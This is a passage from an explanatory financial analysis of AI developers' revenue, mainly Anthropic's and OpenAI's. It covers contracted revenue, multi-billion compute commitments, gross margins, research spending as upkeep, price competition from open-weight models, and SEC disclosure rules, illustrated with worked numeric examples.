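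A business that switches from a paid chatbot to a free one would count as a lost customer in payment data, although its staff may use AI as much as ever. Kharazian told The Information that some businesses had cancelled paid chatbots even as total spending on AI rose (*Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*). They may have been turning to free alternatives, such as the Gemini chatbot that Google includes in its Workspace office software.

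Other businesses keep their supplier but switch to a cheaper model. Kharazian reported in September that some companies were making standard models the default for their staff. The most advanced models' share of tokens had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. A developer that loses revenue this way still has the customer and may have more traffic, so only gross revenue retention would show the loss.

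## How much future revenue is under contract?

A developer whose customers can easily switch is safer if those customers have signed contracts to keep paying. Most of Anthropic's revenue has no such protection, since about 80% of it was consumption-based in the first half of 2026 and many customers can leave at short notice. Meanwhile, some of Anthropic's own contracts to pay for computing run until 2045.

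### Which contracts the total includes

Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue for services a company hasn't yet delivered. Anthropic's figure combines deferred revenue, which is mostly money customers have paid in advance, with amounts due under agreements they can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

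The total depends heavily on the form of the contracts. Suppose five customers each expect to spend $100,000 a month on a model:

| Contract | Contracted revenue on the day of signing |
|---|---|
| Payment by the token, with no minimum | $0 |
| Prepaid credits for three months' use | $300,000 |
| One-year subscription that the customer can't cancel | $1.2 million |
| Two-year contract with a minimum of $50,000 a month | $1.2 million |
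| The same two-year contract, but the customer can leave on 30 days' notice without penalty | About $50,000 |

The last customer adds so little because accounting rules treat a contract as lasting only as long as the customer is bound by it. US rules also let companies leave out contracts with an expected length of a year or less, so some developers could report $0 for the one-year subscription. Companies also don't have to estimate what customers will spend above a contract's minimum.

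A developer that sells prepaid credits receives the cash immediately but records revenue only as the customer uses the credits. Credits usually expire, often after a year, and the developer can then record any unused balance as revenue.

Minimum-spend contracts can make contracted revenue higher when customers use the product less. Suppose a bank promises to spend at least $12 million over two years, and the developer records revenue as the bank uses the model. If the bank uses $1 million worth a month, it meets the minimum after one year and then adds nothing to contracted revenue, even if it keeps using the model at the same rate. If it uses only $300,000 worth a month, $8.4 million of contracted revenue remains after one year.

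### Eleven weeks of revenue

Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue at the end of June 2026. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion averaged $889 million a week, so the contracts were worth about 12 weeks of revenue. By the end of September, contracted revenue had risen to $13.8 billion, but revenue had risen faster, to $1.3 billion a week, so the contracts were worth less than 11 weeks of revenue.

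Anthropic expects to record about 75% of its $13.8 billion in unfulfilled contracts as revenue within 12 months, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (2026). That is about $10.4 billion, or 13% of a year's revenue at October's pace. Only about $3.5 billion is due later, so long contracts can't yet cover much of the business.

Consumption pricing doesn't fully explain why the total is so low. Snowflake also charges by use, but its customers typically commit to spending a certain amount. In January 2025 it had $6.9 billion of contracted revenue, nearly two years' worth.

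AI customers have good reasons not to commit for that long. According to Sacra, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. After such a price cut, a company that had promised to spend a fixed sum on Claude would have to find uses for 25% more tokens or pay for ones it didn't need. The commitment would also make it harder to switch to a rival with a better model.

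### Revenue without contracts

Revenue can recur without a contract, as Rolfes implied when he called Anthropic's revenue repeatable. Google's advertisers can stop spending at any time, but its revenue rose by about 9% in 2009, during a severe recession. Advertisers kept paying because the adverts brought in customers.

Google's advertisers had few alternatives with a similar reach, but many of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI, and some have already cut back on Claude Code because of its cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

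Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers enterprise customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that set a minimum spend. Suppose a customer who spends $100,000 a month commits to at least $80,000 a month for two years and gets a 15% discount. If the customer's usage stays the same, Anthropic's revenue from that customer falls to $85,000 a month, but $80,000 of that is now guaranteed.

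Such a deal protects the developer's revenue for two years but doesn't show that the customer wants the product more than before. A customer who regrets the deal will keep paying until it ends and then leave. If Anthropic's contracted revenue rises sharply in 2027, how strongly that indicates demand will depend on how much of a discount the company gave and how many customers use more than their minimum.

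The campaign hadn't visibly changed the overall picture by September. Contracted revenue rose 28% in the third quarter, while revenue rose 47%.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amendment of 2 November lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, 83 times the contracted revenue the company had in June. The comparison is unfair because the commitments include deals Anthropic signed after September and extend to 2045, and customers would not be expected to sign 19-year contracts for AI services.

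The schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) allows a better comparison. It gives $69.8 billion for the first 12 months and $447.5 billion for the whole period to the end of 2030, from which the other amounts follow:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
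| October 2027 to December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic expects to record $10.4 billion of contracted revenue in the first of these periods, or about 15 cents for every dollar it has to pay in that time. The rest has to come from revenue not yet under contract or from cash in the bank. The payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030, when they average 43% more a year than Anthropic's October revenue run-rate of $81 billion.

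Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft on such terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic pays only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays the payments.

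Not all of the $895.4 billion is fixed, since about $213.8 billion of it belongs to arrangements that include termination rights or that won't begin until certain conditions are met. PitchBook reported earlier in the year that either side could end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals that don't specify a dollar amount. The next amendment, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

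Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to order capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers go to rivals, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are well calibrated, there is still about a one in ten chance that revenue will fall short of the plan.

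### If demand falls and the payments don't

Fixed payments turn a moderate fall in sales into a large fall in profit. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $60 million on computing and $25 million on everything else, for a profit of $15 million. Revenue then drops by 30%. The developer still makes $3 million if its computing bill also drops by 30%, but loses $15 million if the bill is fixed.

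The developer could use the idle computers for research, rent them to someone else or cut prices to attract more work. But if companies everywhere are cutting back on AI, the developer's rivals will have idle computers too, and both rents and token prices will fall.

Anthropic has a large reserve for such a case. According to Sacra, it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised $79.4 billion before fees by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each in its November listing (Anthropic, 2026). The rest of the $81.3 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Together, the September reserve and the proceeds from the new shares come to about $226 billion.

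The table gives a rough estimate of how far revenue could fall before Anthropic needed more outside money. It assumes that revenue stays constant from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and that Anthropic pays the full $447.5 billion scheduled for that period.

| Annual revenue | Revenue over the period | Revenue plus the $226 billion | Left for all other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 billion (October's pace) | $344 billion | $570 billion | $123 billion |
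| $60 billion | $255 billion | $481 billion | $34 billion |
| $40.5 billion (half of October's pace) | $172 billion | $398 billion | −$49 billion |

If Anthropic's other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, excluding a one-off charge for matching donations, they would total about $96 billion over the period. Anthropic could therefore just about reach 2031 without growth, but it would use up most of its reserve. If revenue were $60 billion a year, the company would have to cut its other costs by about two thirds, cancel some contracts or raise more money.

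This is less alarming than the headline total of $895.4 billion, but it leaves little room for a lasting fall in demand. The prospectus warns that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. The calculation also understates those commitments, because it leaves out the $150 billion or more of payments without a fixed amount.

American gas pipeline companies got into similar trouble in the 1980s. During the shortages of the 1970s, they had signed take-or-pay contracts with gas producers, often at high prices. Demand and prices then fell, and in 1984 the federal regulator freed the pipelines' own customers from most of their minimum payments. The customers bought cheaper gas elsewhere, but the pipelines still owed the producers billions of dollars. Most producers settled for a fraction of what the contracts promised. Columbia Gas Transmission, a large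 pipeline company, went bankrupt in 1991 because of its expensive contracts.

The gas producers' experience is a warning for AI developers' suppliers too. A take-or-pay contract guarantees payment only if the buyer has the money.

### How commitments become suppliers' backlogs

When a developer commits to buying computing, its supplier reports the same sum as contracted revenue, which investors often call a backlog. For example, the $44.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Microsoft is future revenue for Microsoft. The supplier can count only what the developer is bound to pay, so a backlog should leave out contracts that the developer is free to cancel.

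Cloud companies have far more revenue under contract than Anthropic does, relative to their size. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $677 billion in its *FY27 Q1* results. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Oracle (ORCL) Cloud Revenue Jumps 121% and its Backlog Hits $664 Billion*. Oracle's revenue for the quarter was about $19.4 billion, up 30% from $14.9 billion a year earlier.

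| Company | Contracted revenue | Latest quarterly revenue | Contracted revenue as a multiple of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | $13.8 billion | $17.0 billion | 11 weeks |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | $677 billion | $92.3 billion | 1.8 years |
| Oracle, August 2026 | $664 billion | About $19.4 billion | 8.6 years |

Much of Oracle's backlog may depend on OpenAI, even though Oracle's revenue looks by far the most secure of the three. The press valued the companies' contract at $300 billion, which would be 45% of Oracle's backlog if Oracle had delivered none of it yet. Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025, or about $281 billion. If OpenAI has made no large new commitment to Microsoft since then, its share of Microsoft's September backlog is probably around 40%.

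AI developers also account for most of the recent growth. Microsoft's backlog rose by 73%, or about $286 billion, in a year when OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI's commitment and Anthropic's $44.9 billion add up to slightly more than the whole increase, although Microsoft was also signing other customers, which added to the backlog, and delivering on older contracts, which reduced it.

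A backlog like this depends on the developer's own sales or its ability to keep raising money. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft were originally worth about $550 billion together, or 11 years of its revenue at November's run-rate of $50 billion. It also has large commitments to other suppliers, and its own customers have made no comparable promise to it. Most of its consumer subscribers can presumably cancel in any month. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much of its business revenue is under contract.

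OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion. Some of the payment may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than a charge for computing, but OpenAI still needed investors' money to cover almost all its other costs, including staff and other suppliers.

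If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle and Microsoft could try to rent the computers to someone else. They would probably have succeeded in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra to get computing at short notice. Finding another customer would be much harder if OpenAI had run short of money because customers everywhere were spending less on AI.

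## Do prices cover the cost of the service and of staying competitive?

If serving a customer costs a developer more than the customer pays, the revenue lasts only while investors cover the difference. Nobody knows how many of these customers would stay if the price rose enough to cover the cost.

### What demand at a low price reveals

Suppose an AI tool has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and each costs $30 a month to serve. The sales show that 1,000 people think the tool is worth at least $20 a month, but not how many would pay enough to cover the cost. If the price rose to $35 and 900 of them stayed, monthly revenue would rise from $20,000 to $31,500 and the losses would end. If only 100 stayed, revenue would fall to $3,500.

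Investors have previously subsidized both demand that depended on low prices and demand that continued after prices rose. In August 2017 the American company MoviePass began offering a cinema visit every day for $9.95 a month, although it paid cinemas the full price of most tickets, typically about $9 each. It had over 3 million subscribers within a year, but it couldn't find a price that covered its costs and kept its subscribers, and it closed in 2019. Uber's investors covered its losses for years while it kept fares low. Fares then rose, and Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, on 9.4 billion trips and deliveries, compared with 6.9 billion in 2019.

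### One subscriber and one metered customer

The table compares a subscriber who pays $20 a month through a phone's app store with a company that buys tokens through a cloud provider. The cloud provider keeps 16%, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic's sales in 2025. The other costs are invented.

| Per month | Subscriber | Same subscriber, triple use | Metered customer | Same customer, triple use |
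|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 | $20 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Inference | $8 | $24 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Reseller's share | $3 | $3 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Support | $1 | $1 | $400 | $400 |
| Left over | $8 | −$8 | $4,000 | $12,800 |

The developer starts with a 40% margin on both customers. When use triples, it loses money on the subscriber but earns more than three times as much from the metered customer. Most of Anthropic's revenue is metered, so most of its growth carries little risk that heavier use will lead to losses. OpenAI depends more on subscriptions.

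The cost of inference also depends on the kind of work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that developers charge five or six times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads because writing costs them more. A model can process a whole prompt at once, but it must produce its answer one token at a time.

### Heavy users of flat-price plans

A few heavy users can make a whole plan unprofitable. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $5 each to serve, and the other ten, who run agents all day, cost $200 each. The developer takes in $2,000 a month and spends $2,450, so it loses $450.

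Raising the price to $25 would produce a profit of $50 if everyone stayed. But light users get the least from the plan, so they are the most likely to leave. If 30 of them did, revenue would be $1,750 and costs $2,300, and the loss would grow to $550. A usage limit works better. If the developer kept the price at $20 and capped the cost of serving each user at $100, its profit would be $550, or $1,350 if all ten heavy users left because of the cap.

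Valuing a subscriber's tokens at the metered price, as critics often do, exaggerates the subsidy. Anthropic sells its Max plans for $100 or $200 a month, according to Sacra. If serving a token costs 15% of its metered price, a subscriber on the $200 plan can use about $1,333 worth of tokens at that price before Anthropic loses money. If serving costs 40% of the metered price, the limit is $500.

Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it more than the company had expected. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers that July, it said one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

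In June 2025, Cursor replaced a fixed number of monthly requests with an allowance of $20 worth of model use, and charged extra for use beyond that. Many customers complained about unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds. Its annualised revenue still doubled to $1 billion by November, so the complaints were a poor guide to what customers as a whole would do.

Anthropic has since moved part of its enterprise business to metering too. Companies on its self-service enterprise plan pay $20 a month per seat, plus the API price for whatever their staff use. Customers have responded to such bills mostly by capping use or choosing cheaper models, as Uber and AT&T did. Subscriptions have also held up, despite usage limits. Sacra's figures imply that they brought Anthropic about $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. The total doesn't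 show how many subscribers cost more to serve than they pay.

Rolfes told Morningstar that he expects pricing to change again, with customers paying for each completed task. Bills would be easier to predict, but the developer would again lose money on any job that used far more tokens than it had planned for.

### How much Anthropic spends on serving customers

Anthropic's filing puts its total compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 at $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports a widely quoted pair of figures for the same six months that needs correcting: $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion is more than the filing's total, so it can't be the cost of research computing or even of all computing.

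The quarterly figures also support the filing's total. Rijo reports that computing took 48% of second-quarter revenue, which is about $5.5 billion. If Kahn's two figures were both for computing, they would leave $6.6 billion for the first quarter, more than Anthropic's total operating costs of about $6.4 billion in that quarter. The filing's total leaves $3.4 billion, which is much more plausible.

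The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the half-year. Adding these to the $8.95 billion for computing gives $12.1 billion, the sum of Kahn's two figures. The match isn't proof, because some of Anthropic's staff work in sales and administration. If the $2.4 billion was all for computing, about $6.5 billion of computing was left for research and other uses.

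Anthropic's margin depends heavily on which of these costs are subtracted from its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion:

| Costs subtracted | Left over | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| Serving customers and the cloud companies' share | About $12.6 billion | 78% |
| All computing | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All operating costs | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

The first row matches the margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The second row assumes that cloud companies still kept 16% of the sales they handled. PitchBook's estimate from before the filing, about 44%, is much closer to the third row, perhaps because outsiders could hardly tell how much of Anthropic's computing served customers.

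An 85% margin is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic sells tokens below cost, but it is very recent. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies a cost of about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was only about 12%.

Cheaper inference and a shift towards customers who pay more per token could both have raised the margin. The margin also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs, since the same chips can serve customers and train models at different times. If $2 billion of the computing costs that Anthropic assigned to other uses had gone to serving customers, the margin would have been 73%, which is still good.

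### Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest results

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

The filing's explanation doesn't give the premium that Anthropic paid for short-term computing. If the premium was above about 13%, Anthropic would have avoided the loss by buying the same capacity at long-term prices. Anthropic plans to replace these short-term purchases with cheaper capacity in dedicated data centres, according to Nolan.

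Companies also publish "adjusted" results, which leave out costs that management considers unrepresentative. Anthropic leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what it leaves out, though technology companies usually exclude share-based pay.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
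| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | About $6.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion | Not published | Not published |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.2 billion | About $2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Neither of Anthropic's two measures is ideal for judging whether customers cover its costs. It is reasonable to exclude the donations, which are unrelated to customers, but less so to exclude share-based pay, because engineers who stopped receiving shares would want more cash. Adding back only the $2 billion of donation charges gives a third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, compared with 8.4% in the second quarter. By this measure, profitability hardly changed, although one published figure went from profit to loss and the other fell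 by four percentage points.

Anthropic's spending on computing is more worrying. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on computing. It rose from less than 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 1.72 in the third. In that third quarter, spending on computing rose by about 80 cents for every additional dollar of revenue, compared with 32 cents a quarter earlier. Some of the additional computing was for research, so the cost of serving each customer may not have risen.

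OpenAI's losses are far larger relative to its sales. Its leaked 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The third-quarter margin of −109% is better than that year's −160%, though the 2025 figure is unadjusted. But adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

Despite these losses, OpenAI may not be losing money on its paying customers. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, had reached about 70% that October. The margin doesn't count the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

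A developer can record the cost of serving free users as part of the cost of its service or, because some of them later subscribe, as a marketing expense. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million and spends $30 million on inference for paying users and $20 million on inference for free ones. Its gross margin is 50% if it counts both as costs of service and 70% if it treats free use as marketing, but its operating result is the same either way.

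Including the cost of free users makes little difference to Anthropic's gross margin. The Information reported in January 2026 that the company expected a 2025 margin of about 40% on paying customers, or 38% with free users included. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly how its 2026 results account for free users, and for OpenAI the cost could be large. If each of its roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe costs 50 cents a month, they cost $1.7 billion a quarter, or 17% of its revenue. OpenAI could drop some of these users, but it would lose future subscribers and people to show adverts to.

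### Is research an investment or upkeep?

If a developer must keep releasing better models to hold on to its customers, part of its research budget is upkeep, like an airline's spending on replacing old planes.

Taking the $9.7 billion as Anthropic's whole research budget for the first half of 2026, its profit without the optional part would have been:

| Share of research that is upkeep | Operating profit | Share of revenue |
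|---|---|---|
| None | $9.0 billion | 55% |
| Half | $4.2 billion | 26% |
| All | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

Anthropic's revenue from customers covered the cost of serving them and of the research needed to stay competitive, unless that research made up more than about 93% of its total research spending. OpenAI's position is much weaker, because its revenue from customers covers less than half of its adjusted costs.

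In a 2025 interview, Amodei argued for treating research as an investment. In his example, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the developer spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 the developer spends $10 billion on a third model. The company loses $100 million, then $800 million, then $8 billion, although every model brings in twice what it cost to train. On this view, the losses come from a decision to grow, and the company could become profitable by growing more slowly.

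But the developer in Amodei's example can stop increasing its training budget and still have to replace its model every year. If it spends $10 billion a year on models that each bring in $20 billion, it has $10 billion a year left for its other costs, and it can't cut the training budget to zero without losing the revenue.

Whether prices cover costs also depends on how long each model keeps selling. A model that costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion a year at an 85% gross margin earns back its training cost in about seven months. If a rival overtakes it after six months, the developer never recovers the full amount. At a 50% margin, earning back the cost takes a year.

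Most of Anthropic's revenue seems to come from recent models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Anthropic's published revenue totals aren't broken down by model, so they can't confirm this figure directly, but a rough check suggests it is plausible. Anthropic was earning about $5.9 billion a month at the end of September 2026 and perhaps $2.5 billion six months earlier, so growth since March made up about 58% of the later amount. If all of that growth went to new models, customers would have had to move only about half of their older spending to new models to reach 80%.

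The figure is weaker evidence for the upkeep view than it appears, because customers may switch to a new Claude model that is better or cheaper even if they would have kept paying for the old one. The cheaper Opus 5.5, for example, leaves them little reason to stay with Opus 5. A high share for new models shows that customers upgrade quickly, but not how many would leave if the upgrades stopped.

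Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent slowdowns are better evidence of what happens when a developer falls behind. Neither firm's revenue collapsed, but both were still spending heavily on research, and customers may have been waiting for the next release. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. A company raising money from investors has some incentive to present its research as essential, but this claim also makes its costs look harder to cut.

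A good part of the research budget therefore looks like upkeep, as long as rivals keep improving. If every developer slowed down together, models would stay competitive for longer and each developer would need less research to keep its customers. A developer that cut back alone would still need as much research as before to keep its customers.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

Even a developer with a good margin today could lose it to price competition. Whether a price cut pays for itself depends on what the service costs to run. If serving a token costs as much after the cut as before, the developer needs this much additional use to keep its gross profit:

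| Cost of serving, as a share of the old price | Additional use needed after a 20% price cut | After a 40% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 31% | 89% |
| 50% | 67% | 400% |

To keep revenue level, a firm needs 25% more use after a 20% price cut and 67% more after a 40% cut. Because serving the extra use adds costs, revenue can grow after a price cut while gross profit shrinks. If the cost of serving each unit falls by the same percentage as the price, the firm keeps its percentage margin, and the extra use that keeps revenue level also keeps gross profit level.

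OpenAI uses cheaper models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to compete on price. According to Sacra, Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter in a week of August 2026, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Because the ranking doesn't measure revenue, it doesn't show that Luna earned more than Opus 5.

Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable computers can run the models and sell access to them. Competition between hosts selling the same model pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A host doesn't have to recover the cost of training, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI need their prices to pay for the next model.

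Until recently, customers who wanted the best results had few such alternatives. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July 2026, competes on complex reasoning and agents as well as price. American hosts such as Fireworks run the model on computers in the United States and don't keep customers' data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were just as good.

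Many buyers still disagree with him. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, five times what it charges for Sonnet 5.5. Yet the most advanced models accounted for 45% of the tokens in Ramp's September data. Customers could easily switch to a cheaper model, so those who pay more presumably think the better one is worth it, at least for their hardest work. Pressure on prices is likely to be strongest for routine jobs, where an older or open model is good enough.

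Subsidies complicate this comparison too. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* describes $100 million of free credits that Anthropic promised to organisations testing its restricted Mythos model, only 0.6% of Anthropic's first-half revenue. PitchBook believes that the cheapest tokens on the market sell for less than they cost to serve, and that private lenders cover the difference. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI would face less price competition when those lenders wanted their money back, and customers who buy only at today's prices would have to pay more or use less.

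## What must firms disclose, and which missing figures would tell most?

OpenAI hasn't published which costs its adjusted results leave out, and Anthropic hasn't published how much business it loses each year. OpenAI is private, so it can withhold almost anything. Anthropic is now listed, but no US rule specifically requires a listed company to report lost customers.

### What a listing changes

A private US company can sell shares to large investors without publishing accounts. Those investors can sue if it deceives them, but everyone else sees only what the company announces or someone leaks. For example, PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion and an adjusted operating margin of −122%. That implies an adjusted operating loss of about $7 billion, but outsiders can't work out the loss before adjustments.

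A listed company must publish yearly accounts checked by an outside auditor, and unaudited accounts for shorter periods in between. If its prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

| Figure | Private US firm | Listed US firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, profit and cash flow | Voluntary | Required |
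| Customers that provide at least 10% of revenue | Voluntary | Required, but without names |
| Contracted revenue | Voluntary | Required, with exceptions for short contracts and some usage-based sales |
| Adjusted profit | Voluntary, with any definition | Voluntary, but the firm must show how it differs from profit under accounting rules |
| Run-rates and user counts | Voluntary, with any definition | Usually voluntary, but the regulator expects a definition |
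| Churn, cohorts, discounts and active seats | Voluntary | Usually voluntary |

Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook's Rolfes told Morningstar that outsiders lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and data on customer concentration. The prospectus included most of these figures, or enough information to estimate them.

The 10% rule becomes less informative as a company grows. At Anthropic, a customer reached the threshold by paying about $460 million in 2025, but could have paid $3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 without reaching it.

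### Rules for performance measures and adjusted profit

In January 2020 the SEC, the US securities regulator, issued guidance on measures such as daily users, subscribers and average revenue per user. A company that publishes such a measure should normally define it, explain the calculation, and tell investors why the measure is useful and how management uses it (*Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis*, Federal Register, 2020). If the method changes, the company should consider explaining the reason and the effect, and recalculating earlier figures if the change is large enough.

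This could have affected OpenAI's subscriber count, which covered only consumer plans in February 2026 but included business plans by December. A listed company that broadened a count like this would have good reason to publish the new figure using the old definition too.

A company has to disclose a measure that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The guidance doesn't list measures that every company must publish, and the company is the first to judge what is material. An AI developer could argue that its churn is too erratic to be useful.

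The rules on adjusted profit are stricter. A listed company must show the closest figure under accounting rules and list what it added or removed. In its filings, it also can't exclude a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is likely to in the next two.

Microsoft's net profit rose 32% to $36.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but only 18% to $36.4 billion without the effect of its investment in OpenAI. That investment had reduced profit by $3.1 billion a year earlier and added $0.2 billion this time. Because Microsoft published both versions, readers can see that much of the 32% increase did not come from selling more software.

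### What a definition can hide

Even a company that publishes churn can choose a flattering formula. Netflix shareholders sued in 2004 over changes in how the company reported customer data (McCarthy, Fader and Hardie, 2017, *Valuing Subscription-Based Businesses Using Publicly Disclosed Customer Data*). At the time, Netflix calculated monthly churn by dividing a quarter's cancellations by its opening subscribers plus everyone who joined, then dividing by three. If a firm starts with 1 million subscribers, gains 500,000 and loses 180,000 in a quarter, this formula gives churn of 4% a month. Counting only the opening subscribers in the denominator gives 6%.

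Peloton's 2019 prospectus included an estimate of each subscriber's lifetime value. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor, thought the formula needed a lot of improvement, but he could check it because Peloton had published it, according to Emory Business' *Why customers hold the key to a company's true valuation*.

Discounts are harder to detect because firms report revenue after subtracting them. A developer that cuts its price by 30% to win a renewal can report the same revenue as one that sells less at full price.

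### AI revenue inside larger companies

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can follow all these rules without publishing their AI revenue. US accounting rules let a company report its results by the divisions its management uses to run the business. Microsoft now has two divisions. Agents and Infra has quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion, and Devices and Consumer has $15.5 billion. Despite its name, Agents and Infra includes a lot of ordinary cloud storage and office software.

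Microsoft has also published an AI run-rate, but not regularly. It gave $37 billion for the quarter to March 2026 and didn't update the figure in July, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's October earnings release contains no AI run-rate.

Microsoft publishes its revenue from OpenAI, which was $24.1 billion in the year to June. That was well under 10% of Microsoft's total, so the rule requiring firms to disclose customers that provide 10% or more of revenue didn't apply. Microsoft probably reported the figure because companies must also disclose large dealings with related parties, such as a firm in which they hold a big stake. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, points out that Microsoft doesn't disclose its margin on these sales.

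The $24.1 billion is about 65% of the $37 billion run-rate. Corden (2026) gives a similar share in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Both percentages are approximate because a year's revenue and a run-rate cover different periods. But most of Microsoft's AI revenue seems to have come from one customer, OpenAI, which relied on investors to pay its bills.

In the next quarter, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft also rose, from $6 billion to $7.2 billion, according to dasTECHNO, so OpenAI probably paid closer to $8.8 billion in cash that quarter.

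In October, Microsoft reported Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. It was $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). Assuming all $10 billion from OpenAI was for Azure, other customers' spending grew by about 19% if OpenAI had spent $3 billion on Azure a year earlier, or by about 33% if it had spent $5 billion. Either figure would still include plenty of computing unrelated to AI.

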